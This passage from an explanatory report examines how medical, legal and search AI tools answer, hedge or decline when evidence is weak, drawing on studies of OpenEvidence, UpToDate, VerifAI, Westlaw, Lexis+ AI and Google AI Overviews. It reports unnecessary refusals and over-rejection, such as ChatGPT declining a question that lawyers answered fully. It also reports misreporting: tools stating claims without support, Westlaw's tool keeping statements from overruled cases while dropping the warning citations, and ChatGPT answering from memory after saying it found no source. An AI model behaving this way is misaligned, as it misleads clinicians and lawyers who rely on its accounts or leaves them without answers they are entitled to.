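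Its other signals are less useful for this purpose. OpenEvidence's *New feature why was this source cited* describes labels for sources that are highly relevant, new or from a top journal. A top journal can publish a small or inconclusive trial, so that label can't replace a grade. The tool also refuses some requests, but Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, describe a refusal based on the subject of the request. When asked for a poem about medicine, the tool replied that the question was outside its scope.

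Martyniuk and McNeil, a librarian and a library assistant at the University of Toronto, also found that the evidence can change between runs. When they asked for a long report on cervical screening twice, a month apart, the first had 13 references and the second had 23. If the letter grade depends on the papers retrieved, the same question could get different grades on different days. They also found that the tool often assumes the user practices in the United States. In *Promise or Precaution*, where 11 clinicians in six countries tested OpenEvidence, searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. Good evidence may therefore support an answer that is wrong for the doctor's country.

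OpenEvidence's references appear to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the claims. In the citation studies described earlier, references that did not support the claims were more common than fabricated ones.

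### UpToDate's two products

Wolters Kluwer instructs Expert AI to use only UpToDate's content. Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues write in the company's 2026 paper *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care* that the system should avoid responding if its search finds no relevant UpToDate content. Kristen Eckler, UpToDate's director of clinical content, defends such refusals in the company's *Clinical intelligence for the AI era requires both expert and machine* (2026) by pointing out that surgeons have to learn when not to operate.

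This rule covers missing evidence but not weak evidence. If an UpToDate article explains that the evidence for a treatment is poor, the system has still found relevant content and may answer. UpToDate's editors review new studies and grade the strength of their recommendations, so much of the judgment happens before anyone asks a question, but the reader sees their caution only if the model repeats it.

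Dardas and colleagues tested 15,681 claims from Expert AI's answers to 1,066 questions to find out how often it goes beyond its sources. They flagged 608 claims (3.9%) as possibly coming from the model's own knowledge, or a little more than one for every two answers. Some of the flagged claims were correct. The test also wrongly flags 1% to 4% of claims, so the true rate could be close to zero or above 2%.

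In a separate test with more than 15,000 criteria written by physicians, they report that Expert AI's answers gave "clinically aligned information" for 99.9% of the criteria assessed. Two general-purpose models left out important information more often. The paper doesn't report how often Expert AI declines to answer, or answers when it should have declined. In *Clinical GenAI tools require experts in the loop*, Wolters Kluwer does list whether the system "should or should not answer" among the things it tests.

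Expert AI is also meant to avoid answers that are accurate but wrong for the patient. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*, it states its assumptions and prompts the clinician for missing details, such as other illnesses or whether the patient is in intensive care. This partly addresses the problem in Shah and Bender's story of the advice nurse, where the right answer depended on something the user had not mentioned.

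The other product, described in Wolters Kluwer's *AI-enhanced search*, answers a clinician's ordinary-language question with word-for-word passages from UpToDate, linked to the highlighted text in the original articles. The passages appear in addition to the usual search results. Wolters Kluwer offers both generated answers and excerpts, but the clinician or the hospital chooses between them, whatever the state of the evidence.

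### Do specialized tools give better answers?

The largest comparison favored OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The main set had 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

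These results call for caution, partly because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company and agreed on the plan for collecting data. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the evaluation. In the main analysis, physicians judged the quality of the sources and the ease of checking them without seeing the citations, though results were similar among physicians who saw the citations. Physicians agreed on which answer was easier to verify only slightly more than expected by chance (a weighted kappa of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement).

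Answer length affected the results too. All four systems had positive accuracy scores when their answer was the longer of the pair, and GPT-5.5's answer was usually shorter. A tool that rightly gave two quotations instead of a full answer would probably be rated lower in this kind of comparison. A developer who used such ratings to improve a tool could train it to say too much.

In an earlier study, general-purpose models instead beat specialized clinical tools in all three evaluations, according to a summary in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*. Feng and colleagues note that the study used questions from a hospital's or company's ChatGPT system and 12 graders from one institution, who scored each answer separately. Each study therefore favored the kind of system its questions came from. Clinicians may take different questions to different tools, in which case both results could be right.

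Neither type of tool has been reliably better on new treatments, where evidence is often thin. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, a 2025 study of heart valve therapies, found that ChatGPT-4o was 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer. The confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 6.14, so the true advantage may have been tiny, and both products have changed since.

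### VerifAI

VerifAI checks its own answers and shows the result to the reader. Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026), in *VerifAI*, built it to answer biomedical questions from 25.5 million abstracts in PubMed, the American government's index of medical papers. It works in three steps:

1. A search that combines matching words with similarity of meaning returns ten abstracts.
2. A small language model, Mistral 7B, writes an answer and cites abstracts for its claims. The researchers had trained it on example answers by GPT-4 Turbo.
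3. A separate entailment model compares each claim with the abstract it cites and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.

VerifAI shows supported sentences in green, partly supported ones in orange, contradicted ones in red and uncited ones in gray. When the reader hovers over a sentence, the system shows the closest sentence from the cited abstract. VerifAI keeps its prose even when the checker finds a problem, and relies on the reader to notice the color and look at the excerpt. In the experiment with colored quotations in scripts about climate change, a similar design raised trust but did not clearly lead people to open more sources.

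Training did teach the model to indicate when it had no usable evidence. Before training, 165 of 908 test answers had no citation, although they used information from the abstracts. After training, only five had no citation, and each stated that the abstracts were irrelevant or insufficient.

Košprdić and colleagues then tested the whole system on 178 questions with expert-written answers. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether VerifAI reached the same conclusion as the experts.

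| Type of question | With abstracts chosen by experts | With VerifAI's own search |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Single fact | 85.7% | 73.5% |
| Summary | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| List | 83.3% | 52.8% |
| All | 81.5% | 70.8% |

The search found none of the experts' chosen abstracts for 42 of the 178 questions. The checker can't detect these misses because it compares claims only with the abstracts the search found, so an incomplete list can appear entirely in green. When a question asks for a list, a system like this should at least warn that the list may be incomplete.

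The checker was 89% accurate on 122 test claims similar to its training data, compared with 80–81% for three versions of GPT-4, which are now old models. On health claims from another collection, its accuracy fell to 52%. It was especially poor at detecting contradictions. In the first set, it missed six of 27 contradictions and labeled four of those six as supported, which would turn a false sentence green. In the second set, it detected only 27% of contradictions. For example, it labeled the claim that the most common side effects of the drug semaglutide affect the heart and blood vessels as having no evidence either way, although the abstract reported that they affect the stomach and bowels.

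### Checking answers against cardiology guidelines

A checker can also trigger corrections. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested this on 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, then GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims. The system retrieved five guideline passages for each general medical claim, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether they supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times.

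The researchers told GPT-5.4 not to hedge, because a checker can miss a vague claim. The system rewrote only refuted claims, so claims that the passages neither supported nor refuted were left unchanged, with the same confidence as before.

The study compared four ways of finding the passages. The researchers ran each three times and reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had flagged as refuted in the original answers. A doctor confirmed which claims were real errors, and 59 remained after the researchers removed repeats.

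| Passages the checker could search | Claims flagged | Flagged claims that were real errors | Distinct errors found in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long passages | 141 | 44.7% | 42 of 59 |
| Short passages | 154 | 46.8% | 42 of 59 |
| Short passages from the right guideline | 157 | 45.2% | 43 of 59 |
| Short passages from the right section | 154 | 50.6% | 47 of 59 |

About half the flagged claims were not real errors. Most of these agreed with the guideline, but the checker had misjudged them. Others matched a different source or an older version of the guideline. A single run found 36–41% of the 59 errors, while three runs together found 71–80%. Each run cost less than two cents per question, so repeating the check is affordable.

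Rewriting fixed many errors but introduced others. The final answers still contained 49 real errors that the checker flagged, 17 of which came from the rewriting. Masimov and colleagues describe a roughly tenfold reduction, but they compare 284 wrong claims at the start with 32 faulty answers at the end. Counting claims both times gives a reduction of about sixfold.

Those 32 answers are 1.7% of the 1,920 produced, but that figure excludes errors the checker accepted. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had picked the claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 claims, or roughly one for every four answers.

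Of the 59 distinct errors, 22 got the strength, direction or official class of the guideline's recommendation wrong. A typical mistake was turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". This is unsafe synthesis, and the instruction not to hedge may have encouraged it.

The results suggest that when the checker flags a claim, the system would do better to quote the guideline's recommendation than to rewrite the claim. A quotation keeps the guideline's wording, and if the search has found the right passage, it is correct whether or not the original claim was wrong.

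Disagreement between checkers could also trigger a step down. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of the 300 claims it reviewed that the first checker had accepted, and the doctor found three of those 11 wrong. Among 89 claims that both models had accepted, the doctor found two wrong. These numbers are small, and GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may miss some of its own errors.

### What regulators require

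American law gives developers a reason to show clinicians the evidence. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. The others require the software to support professionals' decisions, work with medical information and not analyze medical images or signals.

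The Food and Drug Administration explains these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe the software's logic and data in plain language and point out missing or unusual patient information. Since the revision, it does not intend to enforce the rules for medical devices when software offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

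These rules favor visible sources but do not prescribe a form of answer. Either a fluent answer with a panel of sources or a page of quotations could meet the condition. Clinicians must be able to review the evidence, but the condition does not require them to do so. Wolters Kluwer acknowledges in its article on Expert AI that clinicians may not have time to evaluate sources while treating patients.

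The European Union has no matching exemption for recommendations that a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, usually in a class that requires assessment by an outside body. Software that only searches a library normally doesn't count as a medical device. A developer who replaces generated recommendations with search results may therefore change the product's legal status as well as its safety.

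Expert AI is a decision support tool in the United States and some other places, and a reference-only tool elsewhere. University of Latvia Library's *UpToDate AI-enhanced search* says readers can use the search but Expert AI is not available. The library gives no reason, so the cause may be licensing rather than regulation.

The American exemption does not cover software for patients. OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026, says the product is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Patients can also easily use some tools meant for professionals. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, has said that it is only for physicians, but Martyniuk and McNeil found that people can use a limited version without an account. Patients who use it may not know what a C grade means.

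### Time at the bedside

Clinicians' main objection to quotations and links is that they take time to read. Greg Samios, who runs the Wolters Kluwer business that includes UpToDate, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) that clinicians are "pressed for time" and like getting to the right answer quickly. One user had found that a quick search of the older UpToDate during a shift did not always produce an answer. A doctor in an emergency department may not have time to compare five passages, and an answer that comes too late can also harm the patient.

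A short answer saves less time if the doctor has to check it, since paraphrases took longer to verify than quotations in tests by Worledge and colleagues. A tool can also give clinicians both a paraphrase and the source text. VerifAI shows the source sentence when the user hovers, and Expert AI shows the supporting text in a side panel.

Showing excerpts only when the evidence is weak further reduces the extra reading time. Suppose excerpts take a doctor an extra minute to read, and the system uses them for one question in ten. That adds an average of six seconds per question, and the doctor spends the extra minute on the questions where a fluent answer is most likely to be wrong. Even a minute may be too long in an emergency, so the system should put any urgent, well-supported advice first and the excerpts after it.

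## How do legal research tools handle weak or missing authority?

Lawyers use "authority" to mean a source that supports a statement of law. An authority's strength depends on who wrote it, where it applies and whether it is still in force, whereas the strength of a medical source depends mostly on how researchers ran the study.

### What makes a legal source strong

A court must follow binding authority, such as a statute in force in its jurisdiction or a ruling by a court above it. It can choose whether to follow persuasive authority, such as a ruling from another state. In a binding case, only the holding (the court's ruling on the point it had to decide) binds later courts. Side remarks and dissents (opinions by judges who lost the vote) do not. A later court can overrule a case, and a legislature can amend a statute. Some questions remain open because no binding authority answers them.

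A passage often shows none of this, so a lawyer can quote it exactly and still get the law wrong. The first example in the table comes from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026). The others are real errors that *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found in commercial research tools.

| What to check | What the source contains | Why it misleads |
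|---|---|---|
| Does the rule fit the facts? | A federal rule giving 30 days to appeal a civil judgment | The same rule gives 60 days if a federal agency is a party |
| Who is speaking? | A statement that players own what they create in the game Second Life | The court was describing the defendant's announcement, not ruling |
| Which court ruled? | A decision by a panel of Ninth Circuit judges | The full appeals court later overruled the panel on that issue |
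| Is it still good law? | *Arturo D.*, which allowed a search of a car for identification | *People v. Lopez*, which the tool cited in support, overturned it |
| Is the question settled? | Lower-court rulings that disagree about a test for retaliation | A newer appeals court ruling controls |

In the last example, the tool hedged when it should have given a firm answer. Conflicting trials of similar quality are a good reason to hedge a medical answer, but one binding ruling outweighs any number of contrary rulings from lower courts. A legal tool therefore has to rank its sources before checking whether they conflict.

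Taranukhin and Shwartz call a claim warranted if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current and has the legal status the system gives it. They list six things a system can do: answer, narrow the claim, ask for missing facts, warn, correct a false premise or abstain. Asking for missing facts is often better than showing less. If a user asks for an appeal deadline without naming the other party, one question can settle whether it is 30 or 60 days.

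They wrote 18 answers to six difficult prompts to test their labels, not to evaluate any product. The broad refusals made no unsupported claims, but they also left out procedural information the user could have had.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools, which means they registered their questions publicly before testing. The set had 202 questions:

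- 80 on general legal research, including bar exam questions
- 70 whose answers depend on the place or date
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, between March and May 2024. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to use the Westlaw tool and granted access only after the first results came out.

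"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" sorts responses into three categories. An accurate response is correct and cites sources that support its main claims. An incomplete response refuses, misses the question or gives correct information without citations. A hallucinated response contains a false statement or cites a source for a claim that the source does not support. A response that cites an overruled case can therefore count as hallucinated even if the link works.

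| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete response far less often. When it did, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool (see the second-to-last column, calculated from the other figures). Comparing Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI only by their hallucination rate across all questions makes them look equally safe and misses that Ask Practical Law AI had low coverage without low risk.

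The tool searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often found no relevant material. Its refusals reflected this missing material more than caution about weak material. In one answer, it presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, though it cited three articles that discuss the end of that test, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

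Length also affected the results. Westlaw's longer answers contained more statements that could be false, and they took longer to check.

For comparison, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The model answered without documents, and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate.

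Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose, so these rates do not show how often the tools failed in ordinary use. The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth grader, working separately, agreed with 85.4% of the original labels in a sample of 48. The products have changed since the test. LexisNexis has released a second version of its tool, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises reading the study with caution.

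### Newer tests

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published its first legal report in February 2025. It covered seven tasks, such as summarizing documents, but not general legal research. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from the tasks the report covered.

Vals AI's second report, its October 2025 *VLAIR* study of legal research, compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers who used no generative AI, on 200 questions from law firms. The AI products earned 78–81% of the points for accuracy. The lawyers earned 71%, according to Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025). The specialized products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on citation quality. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower.

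The scoring gave tools little reason to synthesize less when authority was weak or missing. A wrong answer and no answer both earned zero for accuracy. An answer that cited superseded law, which could be a serious error in court, could still earn two of the three points for citations. Alexi could not find the right documents for two questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT each could not find them for eight. Some of their explanations earned partial credit, but ChatGPT would still answer from its own knowledge after reporting that it could not find a law or judgment.

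On one question, about the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT did not answer and suggested the Federal Election Commission's website, which is close to giving links only. This fallback was unnecessary, since the lawyers answered the question perfectly.

The list of participants also limits what the report shows about the market. It includes no Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis product, and vendors could withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is a customer. Legaltech Hub supported the original project, according to LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study*.

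In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the two large vendors' tools for surveying the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables that government lawyers had compiled.

| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
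| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research system | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but made opposite errors. Westlaw's tool often reported laws that did not exist. When asked whether a state could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it sometimes cited laws about child support. The Lexis tool missed most of the laws. It listed states, and a lawyer could easily assume that a state missing from the list had no such law. Half of the Lexis tool's answers to 24 questions changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

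Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA. The researchers found 135 cases where STARA was right and the government tables were wrong, and raised its measured accuracy to 92%, but they did not fully correct the results for the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool was at a further disadvantage because the researchers had to cut background information to fit its limit of 300 characters per question.

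*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do when the right authority is missing. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to choose the holding from five options or answer that none was right. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

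On those questions, six ordinary language models still picked a holding 38–86% of the time, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing so least often (37.8%). Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked one 30.1% of the time. But Jev also rejected all the options on 26.2% of the questions where the right holding was present, compared with 4.2% for Gemini. Most of the models were inexpensive, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger settings might do better.

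Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when a second model, pplx-decider, chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. Unnecessary reviews, where a person has to look although the right holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs *k* times as much as an unnecessary review, the second model is worth using when

(18.4 − 9.4)*k* > 12.7 − 3.0

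which means *k* > 1.08. So the check pays off even if a wrong citation is only slightly worse than an extra trip to the law library.

### What the tools show the lawyer

Legal products give lawyers several ways to judge an answer, each with a weakness.

| Feature | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linked citation | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| Citation flag | Later courts have questioned or overruled the cited case | Problems with another case that the cited one describes |
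| List of retrieved documents | What the search found | Which passage, if any, supports each sentence |
| "No answer found" message | The search found nothing suitable | Whether the law is silent or the search failed |

LexisNexis promises "hallucination-free linked legal citations" in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, its reply to Magesh and colleagues. That promise doesn't guarantee that a linked case fits the question. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case by a different judge.

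Flags are more useful because they carry information from outside the cited case. Westlaw's KeyCite puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point, and Lexis has a similar service, Shepard's. But a flag on the cited case is not enough. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test as current and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so it had a positive Shepard's symbol. But the answer relied on *Reynolds*'s description of an older case, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled.

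Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool made several statements that came from overruled or reversed cases but had no citation, so readers saw no warning. They suspect that the tool wrote the statements first, then left out citations to cases with a red flag. If so, the filter removed the citations but left the unreliable statements in the answer. It would be safer to delete such a statement, or to quote the case with its flag showing.

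A "no answer" message is also ambiguous. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, advertised that its CoCounsel assistant would either answer from reliable sources or not "answer at all". A lawyer who gets no answer needs to know what the tool searched, because finding no ruling is informative if the tool searched every federal appeals court but not if it searched a small library of articles.

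Thomson Reuters has a benchmark called CoCoBench. Writing for the company in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, Alexander (2026) argues that bar exam questions and similar tests are poor measures of real legal work. That criticism is fair, but Magesh and colleagues warn against relying on vendors' own tests, noting that vendor-led audits of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems.

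### Who answers for a false citation

American courts hold the person who files a document responsible for its citations. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned lawyers who had filed cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association's rules require lawyers to be competent and to supervise work done for them, and its Formal Opinion 512 tells them to verify what AI produces.

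Using a specialized legal research tool does not excuse a failure to check its output. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which a federal court in New York considered in October 2026, the person who wrote several filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Demir describes the case and also cites *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, for the rule that lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source.

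A junior lawyer's misuse of AI can also create problems for the supervising lawyer. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a sanctions hearing that Judge Linda Kevins of New York held over a junior defense lawyer's brief before deciding *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (2026). The junior lawyer had apparently used AI for the research and the argument, had not checked the result, and had been untruthful about using AI. The supervising lawyer also apologized, and mentioned believing that the firm had recently acquired a version of Westlaw with AI.

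Penalties vary. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York fined one lawyer $1,500 and ordered extra training. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state courts have not imposed large fines on people who represent themselves.

Invented cases are only part of the problem. By October 19, 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that checking whether the case exists would not have caught.

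### Do lawyers need only excerpts?

If lawyers must read every source anyway and write the argument themselves, a tool could find the passages and leave the reasoning to them. NYSBA's *AI and the Courts* takes a similar view: "AI can point to the law. But AI is not the law." Magesh and colleagues also think searching by meaning could be valuable regardless of what the system then writes. In earlier tests, quotations were quicker to verify than paraphrases.

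The causes of the 2024 errors show how much this would help. Their percentages total more than 100 because one error could have several causes.

| Cause | Westlaw | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 61% | 28% | 49% |
| Poor retrieval | 20% | 47% | 34% |
| Authority that does not apply | 23% | 38% | 34% |

Excerpts would probably have prevented many of Westlaw's errors, since its tool often found good sources but described them incorrectly. They would have helped less with Lexis+ AI. A lawyer can often tell from an excerpt that it is about the wrong subject, but not that the case has been overruled.

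Some legal questions can't be answered by quoting a single passage. A lawyer may need to know that no court has decided an issue, or which of the 50 states have a certain law. A tool can support such an answer only by combining many sources and stating what it searched.

Lawyers don't always supply the missing reasoning either. On a Vals AI question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, the lawyers cited the statute and one ruling but barely explained the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80–100%. The grading may have favored longer answers, but a client would need to know the exceptions too.

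Excerpts are a worse fit for people without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that these people often describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception, which a model may then accept. Unlike a page of quotations, a written answer can correct the misconception. For example, when asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate due process, Lexis+ AI replied that negligence cannot but intentional interference can, and cited cases for both points.

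For most legal questions, excerpts work best with a short statement of their legal status: which court ruled, when, whether the passage is part of the holding, and whether the ruling binds the court hearing the case. If the question is settled, the tool can begin with the answer. For someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, it should first state that they have 60 days to appeal because the department is a federal agency, and then show both the 30-day and the 60-day provisions.

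## When do public search engines show a summary, and when only links?

Google Search is the most widely used system that chooses between a written answer and links. For some queries, it adds an AI Overview, a summary written by a Gemini language model, to the links. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining AI Overviews* that more than 2 billion people see these summaries each month.

When Google withholds a summary, readers still get the ordinary results, which are links with short excerpts. If it withholds one unnecessarily, most readers only spend a little more time reading. Because this harm is small, Chow's rule implies that Google should require high confidence before it shows a summary.

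### Data voids

Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon shared absurd ones. For the query "How many rocks should I eat?", the summary relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Another summary suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, an idea that came from a discussion forum.

About two weeks after the launch, Google said that its summaries rarely invent things because the model works from search results. It blamed most errors on misread queries, misread language on web pages, and a lack of good information. It also said that many of the screenshots circulating were fake.

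A shortage of good pages on a question is called a data void. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat or written seriously about it, so the joke was one of the few pages that matched the query, and the summary accurately repeated a worthless source.

Google reported more than a dozen technical changes, including these:

- It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, which should not get a summary.
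- It limited the use of satire and humor.
- It limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content that could give misleading advice.
- It restricted summaries for queries where they had not proved helpful.
- It tightened the conditions for health queries. It already aimed to show no summaries for hard news.

In a data void, the only relevant page may be satire. Filtering it out leaves the system with nothing to summarize, so the system must also withhold the summary.

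Google added that fewer than one in 7 million queries with a summary had produced a violation of its content policies. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't measure how often summaries were wrong. On accuracy, Google wrote only that the summaries did about as well as featured snippets, the text extracts it already showed above some results.

### Google's stated rule

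Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing a summary. The summary should add something to the ordinary results, and Google's systems should have high confidence in its quality. Google applies a higher standard to sources for queries about health, money and similar matters. It also tries to avoid summaries on highly sensitive topics and in data voids, and may leave them out for breaking news. Google publishes no thresholds and does not explain how its systems measure confidence.

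The same document describes a fallback for AI Mode, a separate part of Google Search that answers more complex questions and lets users ask follow-ups. AI Mode would generally show web results instead of an answer if confidence in the answer was not high. Google called this a precaution for an early test and expected AI Mode to answer more questions over time. The test has since become a full product, with more than a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to PPC Land.

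Both rules determine whether an answer appears, not how firmly it is worded. For many health and money queries, the summary includes advice to consult an expert or verify the information, but this advice is general and doesn't indicate how good the evidence is. In tests for *Google Search*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, both AI features presented right and wrong answers with the same confidence.

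### The liver test searches

In early January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that AI Overviews were giving inaccurate health information. Search Engine Journal recounts one example, in which a summary listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The head of a cancer charity called this "completely wrong information".

The *Guardian* found that Google's AI summaries about liver blood tests gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). A person with serious liver disease could conclude that their results were normal and put off further care.

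On January 11, the *Guardian* reported that Google had removed the summaries for two queries:

- "what is the normal range for liver blood tests"
- "what is the normal range for liver function tests"

Gizmodo found that people who entered these queries now saw short excerpts from ordinary results. But the *Guardian* still got summaries for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT means liver function test). Storyboard18 reports that no summaries appeared for any of the variations tested several hours later, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode. Google may have widened the restriction by then, or the summaries may have appeared only intermittently.

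Google declined to discuss individual removals but told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. This does not fully answer the complaint. A range can match a good website and still be wrong for the reader, because the right answer depends on a fact the user has not given, as with the appeal deadline in the legal example.

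Google wrote in 2024 that it does not simply fix queries one by one. Outsiders can't tell how it removed these summaries, but at first the effect was much the same as blocking two exact phrases. All four queries ask for the same information and would probably retrieve similar pages, so the evidence has the same weakness each time. A rule based on the evidence would cover every wording. For example, if the sources give different ranges for different patients, the system could say so in the summary, ask for the missing details or show excerpts. The excerpts would need to include the conditions, since a copied row of numbers can be as misleading as a summary.

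Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and suggests asking several versions of a question. A user who followed this advice when searching for the liver tests could have brought back the summary that Google had just withdrawn.

### Which searches get a summary?

Google does not publish its thresholds for showing summaries, so outsiders have to infer them from search results. Xu and colleagues, whose work was discussed earlier under citations, also measured when summaries appear. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, their program collected trending American queries in 19 categories and used them to run 55,393 Google searches. It opened a fresh browser for each search so that earlier searches could not affect the results.

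| Type of query | Searches | Share with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Not questions | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
| Science | 1,560 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 9.6% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |

A query's wording made a large difference to whether a summary appeared. Summaries appeared for 84.3% of queries that began with "how" and 47.9% of those that began with "who". Longer queries also produced summaries more often, even when they were not questions. The liver test searches briefly reversed this pattern, when the full questions had lost their summaries but the abbreviated phrases still produced them.

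Xu and colleagues see the low rates for politics and law as consistent with Google's policy of caution on sensitive topics. But travel (8.7%) and sports (9.8%) had similar rates, and few people would call those sensitive. Health is clearly sensitive, yet its rate was almost twice the average. People may also phrase queries differently from one topic to another, and the rates by topic do not separate the effect of phrasing from the effect of the topic itself.

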